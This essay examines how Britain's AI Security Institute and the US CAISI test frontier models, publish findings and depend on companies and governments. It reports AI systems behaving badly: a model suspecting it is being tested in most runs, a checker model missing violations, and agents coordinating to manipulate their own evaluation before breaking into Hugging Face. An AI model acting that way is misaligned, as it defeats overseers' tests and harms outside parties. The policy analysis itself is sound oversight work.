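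The seventeen-day gap was short, and nothing suggests that it harmed anyone. But the institute could not end the delay by itself, which showed that it needs the goodwill of the American government as well as that of the companies.

Dependence on companies' goodwill can also make the institute less candid, even if no company asks for anything. Suppose testers find a serious flaw in a model and expect to test five more models from the same developer. Publishing the flaw under the company's name would warn everyone, but it might also raise the chance that the company stops cooperating by 10 percentage points. On average, the institute would lose half a model's worth of testing. It could instead report the flaw privately, get it fixed and keep its access. Private reporting will often look better in each case, and after several years the public record would be much more reassuring than what the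 testers had seen.

The nonprofit evaluator METR works under clearer terms, at least at one company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and wrote that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also works there by invitation,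 which Anthropic could withdraw. Still, outsiders know what the company may remove from METR's reports, and the British government could publish equivalent terms for its own institute.

### What the institute publishes

In February 2024 the institute said it would publish only a selection of its test results, leaving out anything proprietary, sensitive or relevant to national security. It would also keep details of its methods secret so that developers could not train a model to pass its tests. It did not intend to certify any model as safe, and it described itself as a second check on companies' own testing.

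In May 2024 the institute published results for five models and reported that it had got around the safeguards of all of them. It identified the models only by colour, so customers could not tell which companies made them. By the end of that year it was publishing joint assessments of named models with its American counterpart. In November 2026 its directors gave the prime minister specific, unflattering figures about a named OpenAI model, and he published them.

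Companies learn more than the public because the institute tells them about the flaws it finds so that they can fix them before release. Ministers get private briefings. Some of this secrecy is clearly right, since a full account of how to get around a model's safeguards would help criminals. However, the institute is not required to publish a list of the models it has tested or been refused access to, which would reveal no dangerous details. MPs could use such a list to learn about refusals without relying on newspapers.

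The institute does not publish internal disagreement. It has no outside members to write a minority view, and nobody expects civil servants to dissent in public. SAGE's minutes at least recorded a view agreed among scientists from many universities. When the institute's directors write "we believe", outsiders cannot tell how many of their staff think the danger is exaggerated or understated.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

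The AI Security Institute (2026) made its case to Burnham in a four-page letter signed by de Zoete and Burnikell. The letter reached him on a Sunday, the day before he was due to appear before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of House of Commons committees. A few days earlier, the government had disclosed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that it thought AI tools had probably made possible.

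Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The office did not say who had requested the letter. The timing suggests that officials wanted it for the hearing. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter arrived and had the four principles of his response ready the day after.

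In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the two directors argued that the means of overseeing AI are not keeping up with its development. They wrote that AI companies now use their models to build the next ones, and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development. If AI could build better AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement, development could accelerate much further. The directors also wrote that nobody knows how to make sure that a model always does what its developers intend, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would work on more capable systems, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

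They backed this with figures, which fall into two groups.

| Finding | Who measured it |
|---|---|
| AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Each OpenAI researcher directs almost six working days of AI agents' work per day, up from half a day in early 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, with Anthropic's internal data |
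| The length of hacking tasks that AI can complete alone was doubling in under five months by February 2026, down from eight | The institute |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected in 85% of test runs that it was being tested | The institute |
| Astra missed 19% of known violations when it checked another model's work, and 51% when it also saw that model's reasoning | The institute |

ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, has the fullest summary of this evidence, and Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported the hacking figures. A doubling time of eight months means that the tasks get almost three times as long in a year. At five months they get more than five times as long.

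The result on test awareness weakens much of what any testing body can conclude, including this one. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2 percent of runs when it thinks nobody is checking, and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, testers would see about 20 violations in 1,000 runs. If it suspected one in 850 of those runs, it would break its rules in about 3 of the other 150, and the testers would report a rate of 0.3 percent, nearly seven times too low. Astra may not behave this way, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. But the directors were more candid than most advisory bodies, because they were in effect telling the prime minister that their own good news is now less reliable.

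The monitoring result is odd because one would expect a checker to catch more violations when it can see another model's reasoning. Perhaps Astra accepted plausible excuses in that reasoning. Companies already rely on AI checkers because people cannot read everything. According to ai-monitor, Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at a time on an internal platform. Its automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 records, and people had looked at roughly 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

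The directors also described OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 in more detail than the UN panel's announcement did. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

The institute measured the models' abilities and their behaviour in tests, but it had to take the evidence on self-improvement from the companies and from METR. Any company can stop publishing such figures, which would leave a gap in a central part of next year's letter. The directors also noted that companies use their strongest models internally for months before any government tester sees them. An institute that mainly tests models shortly before release will therefore start testing after the stage its directors worry about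 most has begun.

### How certain the directors were

The directors heavily qualified their main conclusion, writing that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also said it was highly uncertain how far AI would go in building its own successors.

This is honest, but "could" is vague in the same way as "unlikely", and a prime minister deciding how much to spend, or how far to antagonise the companies, would want a range of numerical estimates. The institute could have polled its technical staff anonymously to get one. Newspapers would have focused on the highest estimate, which may be why civil servants prefer words to numbers.

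Burnham handled the uncertainty better than ministers had handled Southwood's over BSE. He read the main conclusion to MPs with its qualification intact, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In his press statement he went further than the directors, saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". But anyone could compare the statement with the letter within hours, because the letter was already on the government's website.

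### What the government did

The passages that Burnham read out, and those that journalists quoted, describe the danger without recommending a policy. Burnham supplied the policy himself. He called for an international agreement on four principles:

1. People must be able to control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
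3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
4. AI should serve good ends, and developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact". He has created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

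Most of this response was probably under way before the letter arrived, though few advisory bodies see one like it within a day. Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he told MPs that his intervention also came from conversations with developers and other leaders. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, pointed out that the principles echoed a report that MPs had published two weeks earlier. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions made the subject urgent. The letter gave Burnham a useful, authoritative text to read out, but the episode is weak evidence that the institute changed his mind.

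In the response, Burnham also asked much more of other governments than of the companies. He asked developers to be transparent and to work with the institute, but announced no power to make them do so. Byrne raised Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence and asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham answered that even some people in the industry now thought intervention was necessary. In October Narayan had promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government was then considering how to make organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses under a cybersecurity bill, which is different from letting the institute inspect a model.

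Writing the standards may also make the institute less independent. Its staff have so far reported on what models can do. Once governments are negotiating over the institute's proposals, the same staff will have to judge whether those proposals work, and will have a reason to hope so. Phillips wanted to keep scientists away from this kind of choice. But the government has few other people who understand the subject well enough to write the standards.

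### Should the institute have its own law?

The campaign group ControlAI wants Parliament to make the institute an independent regulator of frontier AI that can enforce safety standards. RUSI, a defence and security think tank, has published a guest commentary that also objects to voluntary testing but mainly calls for a ban on developing superintelligence in Britain.

The events of September 2026 are the best argument for a law requiring companies to submit their models. Under such a law, the White House's request would have forced companies to choose between two governments, and they might have told Washington that they could not comply. A law could also protect testers' candour, because testers entitled to see a company's next model would not have to worry about how it took their report on the current one. And a mandate written by Parliament would be harder to narrow than one that Kyle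 could change without legislation.

There are also good arguments against it. Most frontier developers are American, and a company that disliked a British testing law could launch its products in Britain later or not at all. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, would have more trouble avoiding the law. A law about releases would also not cover the internal models that the directors described. The institute could end up knowing less after gaining legal rights, because companies may tell a friendly tester things that they would hide from a regulator able to fine them. Legislation takes a year or more, and by then the bill's definitions may be out of date.

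Another argument is that the institute is influential because it is close to the prime minister, but more independent bodies can be influential too. The institute's directors wrote to him on a Sunday, and he read their words to Parliament the next day. A regulator at arm's length might have published a better report that went unread in Downing Street. However, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official economic forecasts, is independent by law, has a legal right to the government's information and can publish without ministers' approval. Chancellors change their budgets because of its forecasts, including some they dislike.

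That example suggests separating the measures that ControlAI combines. Parliament could set out the institute's mandate, give its director a fixed term, and require it to publish an annual assessment and a list of the companies that had refused it access. These measures would not need the companies' or the US government's consent, and they would not make the institute a regulator. A right to test models before their release in Britain would be more valuable but harder to enforce. Another body could impose fines and bans, so that developers would not have to disclose problems to the body that punishes them. The government would lose the most, because it could no longer decide whether to publish a letter like the one of 29 November. Burnham chose to publish that letter when it supported what he wanted to do. A prime minister hoping to reassure investors might have kept it private.

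Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access and do more other work. It could set requirements for private British firms that test AI, and lead research on problems such as how to trace what AI agents have done. Many testers abroad already use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, and no company can take that away. This shift would make the institute less vulnerable to a repeat of what happened in September. But the government hopes that the British market for checking AI will be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and an institute responsible for helping that industry grow would have a reason to go easy on it.

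## AI advice to the US government

Britain's institute lost access to new American models for 17 days in September 2026, reportedly because the White House had asked developers to hold them back. The White House has much more power over the US government's own testers. On President Biden's instructions, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its staff are government employees, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on balanced membership and public access to papers do not cover them. Three committees of outsiders have also advised the government on AI.

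### The old mandate and the new one

NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (May 2024) sets out the institute's first goals. Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, replaced them with six tasks, listed in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | "Advance the science of AI safety" | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
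| Guidance | Spread "the practices of AI safety" | Guidelines on security, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| Dangers to study | Safety in general, starting with the lack of agreed ways to measure it | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Other countries | Work with their AI safety institutes | Assess adversaries' AI, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

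The word "safety" appears in all three of the 2024 goals but in none of the six 2025 tasks. Staff could still interpret the new list broadly, because Lutnick's announcement also mentions finding vulnerabilities in American systems, and the phrase "such as" allows for dangers that the list omits. But the word "demonstrable" makes it hard to include loss of control, which nobody could have demonstrated in 2025. OpenAI's agents made it easier to demonstrate when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but staff who had waited for such a case would have started work only after the break-in.

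CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation could also discourage candour, because it has to measure the dangers of American models while arguing against other countries' rules for them. If its staff reported a serious flaw in an American model, a European regulator could cite the report to justify a new rule.

People disagreed at the time about how much the renaming mattered. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie was right that the testing would continue, but Carvao's reading fits better with what the public has since been allowed to see.

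By November 2026 the office had a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's page of that title lists six tasks nearly identical to Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so the change does not mean that the office now studies more powerful systems. Most people still call it CAISI.

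### What CAISI published

At the end of 2024, the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After the US institute was renamed CAISI, its best-known public evaluations were of Chinese models.

The first evaluation, in September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

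These reports are useful to a company choosing a model, and CAISI ran the same tests on both countries' models, but it used the American ones only as a baseline. The American models complied with 8 percent of malicious requests, which looks good beside 94 percent but amounts to 800 out of every 10,000. A report on those models alone might have led with that figure. The public heard about flaws in American models mostly from the developers. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI had since fixed.

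In June 2026 the White House restricted publication further. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

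There is a reasonable case for classifying some of this work, since it could help attackers and the NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted that case in his letter but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that publishing findings helps American researchers and alerts businesses to unsafe Chinese models. His argument is about national advantage and would not require CAISI to publish anything unflattering about an American company.

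CAISI made at least one exception to the pause. The Chinese company Z.ai released the GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, and CAISI's assessment of it was on NIST's website in late November. A report on a Chinese model reveals as much about CAISI's methods as a report on an American one would, so the need to protect those methods cannot fully explain the difference in treatment, but the need to protect American developers' trade secrets might.

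The White House has also kept its rules for testing AI models secret. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the government then declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The same summer, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, removed the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) connects that change to a dispute over population statistics, but the policy covers the whole department, including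 CAISI.

### Leaders, money and access

CAISI lost two directors in the spring and summer of 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His recent work for a company he would be testing may have been a fair concern, but the government could have considered it before hiring him. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run CAISI since then as acting head.

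The technical staff are better than this turnover suggests. Transformer reports that many people consider them some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But there are few of them, and Britain's institute has more than three times as many staff. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer counts $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year government loan.

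Like the British institute, CAISI tests models only by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing in May 2026, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. The Commerce Department removed its description of the three new agreements from its website that month without explanation. Access also doesn't guarantee that CAISI will produce findings developers use or acknowledge. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit Britain's institute with finding several vulnerabilities but don't credit CAISI with finding any.

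In the autumn, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News, which carried the story, fear that officials could alter or mute the findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISI more money and attention, and Britain's institute has accepted a similar arrangement. But Britain's prime minister has lately published his institute's warnings, while the White House has kept CAISI's from the public.

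### The order against Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic shut off both models for every customer (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning. By 1 July the department had agreed to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

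CAISI had a part in this, probably a small one. Transformer reports that CAISI staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that someone briefed Fall on its technical capabilities. The decision came out of a contest among people close to the president, including the chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline. The Treasury secretary and the chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access.

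CAISI does not appear to have published its tests of either model, and news that it had to pause its public reports came on the day Anthropic released the models. The test results could have helped settle the dispute. Britain's institute got around the safeguards of all five models it described in May 2024, so a successful bypass alone does not set a model apart. If testers got past Fable's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts and a rival's in 28 of 100, an order against Anthropic alone would be hard to justify. The order would look much more reasonable if they got past the rival's in only 2. CAISI could have published such counts without describing how any of the attempts worked.

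Officials were entitled to make the decision themselves, because an export ban affects trade and diplomacy, which CAISI's engineers know little about. But in his report on BSE, Phillips wanted the public to see the scientific advice behind such decisions. In this case, even Anthropic had few ways to force the government to show its evidence, because American law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions.

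### Committees of outsiders

Companies have had a large share of the seats on all three outside bodies.

| Body | Who appoints members | Company members | Work on AI risk | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee | Commerce secretary | A little under half of the first 27 | Reports and recommendations from 2023 | Still in law |
| Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board | Homeland security secretary | 13 of 22, all heads of companies | One voluntary framework, November 2024 | Dissolved in January 2025 |
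| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | President | Nearly all of the first 13 whom Trump named | Trump has commissioned a report | Each president sets up a new one |

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in a law passed at the start of 2021, and the first members joined in 2022. They included people from Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Anthropic, along with academics and a trade unionist. The committee met in public. Its first annual report, in 2023, urged agencies and companies to adopt NIST's framework for managing AI risks. According to NIST (2024), Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 put many of the committee's recommendations into practice. NIST provides the committee's staff, so it had an interest in making this claim, but the order did give NIST a large role.

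The homeland security board was much closer to the AI companies. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company. Three of the 13 executives ran an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor, which buy AI and so have different interests from the companies that sell it. The other members were academics, officials and civil rights leaders. The board's framework asked developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and to support independent assessments of any that could threaten power grids or other essential services. Following it was voluntary, and the board lasted only two months after publishing it, too soon to tell whether developers had followed it. The new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees at once, so it was not objecting to this board's work in particular.

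The president's council is the oldest of these bodies in form but has the least continuity. Biden's members were mostly academics, and their main report on AI, in April 2024, was about speeding up scientific research. Trump replaced the council in January 2025 but did not name any members until March 2026. His first members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had commissioned the council to write a report on risks. Its members know a lot about the technology, but the company heads have a lot of money in it and would probably all lose from strict rules.

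### Advice the sponsor can end

The homeland security board lasted the shortest time of these bodies, ending nine months after its members were announced. An executive order and a department's decision had created it, and a new president could reverse both without anyone's consent. No law established the AI Safety Institute either, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could rewrite its mandate in a press release.

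Congress can make an advisory committee hard to abolish by establishing it in law, but it cannot easily make a president listen to it. The National AI Advisory Committee was established by law, yet Trump turned to a different body when he wanted a report on risk. The Clean Air Act provides for CASAC, but three administrations in a row still replaced or dismissed its members.

The expertise inside NIST survived best. Its staff tested models under both presidents, and the number of companies with agreements rose from two to five. The companies' support probably helped. OpenAI publicly asked for more money and backing for CAISI after the White House restricted it. An advisory body that loses its sponsor's favour can last longer if the industry supports it, but that support also gives it a reason to please the industry.

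A new government should be able to choose new advisers, and ending a board made up mostly of company heads may not have deprived the public of much good advice. The public loses more when a sponsor keeps the experts but stops publishing their work. CAISI's tests continue, but outsiders cannot check them or find out whether officials have ignored them.

### Three bills as designs for advice

The modest remedy is to write CAISI into law roughly as it is. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department exists to promote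 business. Britain's agriculture ministry had the same conflict over BSE. But Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were under consideration in early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

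| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |

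Under any of these bills, the regulator would answer to the Commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time. Unless Congress gives the regulator's head a fixed term, a president could remove that person as quickly as the White House removed Burns. The Supreme Court might not accept such a term. In 2020 it ruled that Congress could not protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director from dismissal, although courts have allowed some protection for lower officials.

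The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would move much of the judgement outside government. This would make it harder for a president to replace all the evaluators at once, and would draw on organisations that already have the skills and can pay more than NIST does. But if developers choose and pay their evaluators, as companies do with accountants, an evaluator who finds too many problems may lose the next contract. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators to companies itself and collecting the fees in a common fund.

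The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on access. Its evaluators would see models before a company used them internally, the stage that worried the British institute's directors in their November letter. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Early access would support these limits, because evaluators could only give useful advice on them if they knew what was happening inside the company. Companies can object that outsiders with this much access are a security risk, and that officials might set the limits badly because nobody has much experience setting them. Officials who spend years inside one company may also come to see its problems the way its staff do.

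A right to test a model does not include a duty to publish the results. Obernolte introduced the earlier version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its supporters. It would have required companies to produce model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results), undergo audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such requirements get information out even when the government would rather not publish it, but companies write their own model cards.

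The MONITOR Act could force more disclosure as a side effect, because a company refused permission to release a model could normally challenge the refusal in court, and the government would then have to give reasons. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does case by case. The FDA's record suggests one drawback of requiring approval. Officials get blamed when a product they approved harms people, but rarely when they keep a safe one off the market, so they tend to be strict, as the FDA was at first with some drugs that its advisers supported.

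Supporters of a lighter law worry about slowing American developers and about companies facing different rules in every state. Obernolte's July bill would have set uniform national standards, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation in September. His administration has since moved somewhat toward it, and a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

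The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If the hacking tasks that AI can complete keep doubling in length every five months, the rate Britain's institute estimated early in 2026, they would be about 12 times as long by then. The regulator needs the delay to hire people, because CAISI's present staff could not do the job. The 18 months have not begun, because the bill is not yet law. Unpassed bills expire when Congress's term ends in early January, so the sponsors of all three will have to start again.
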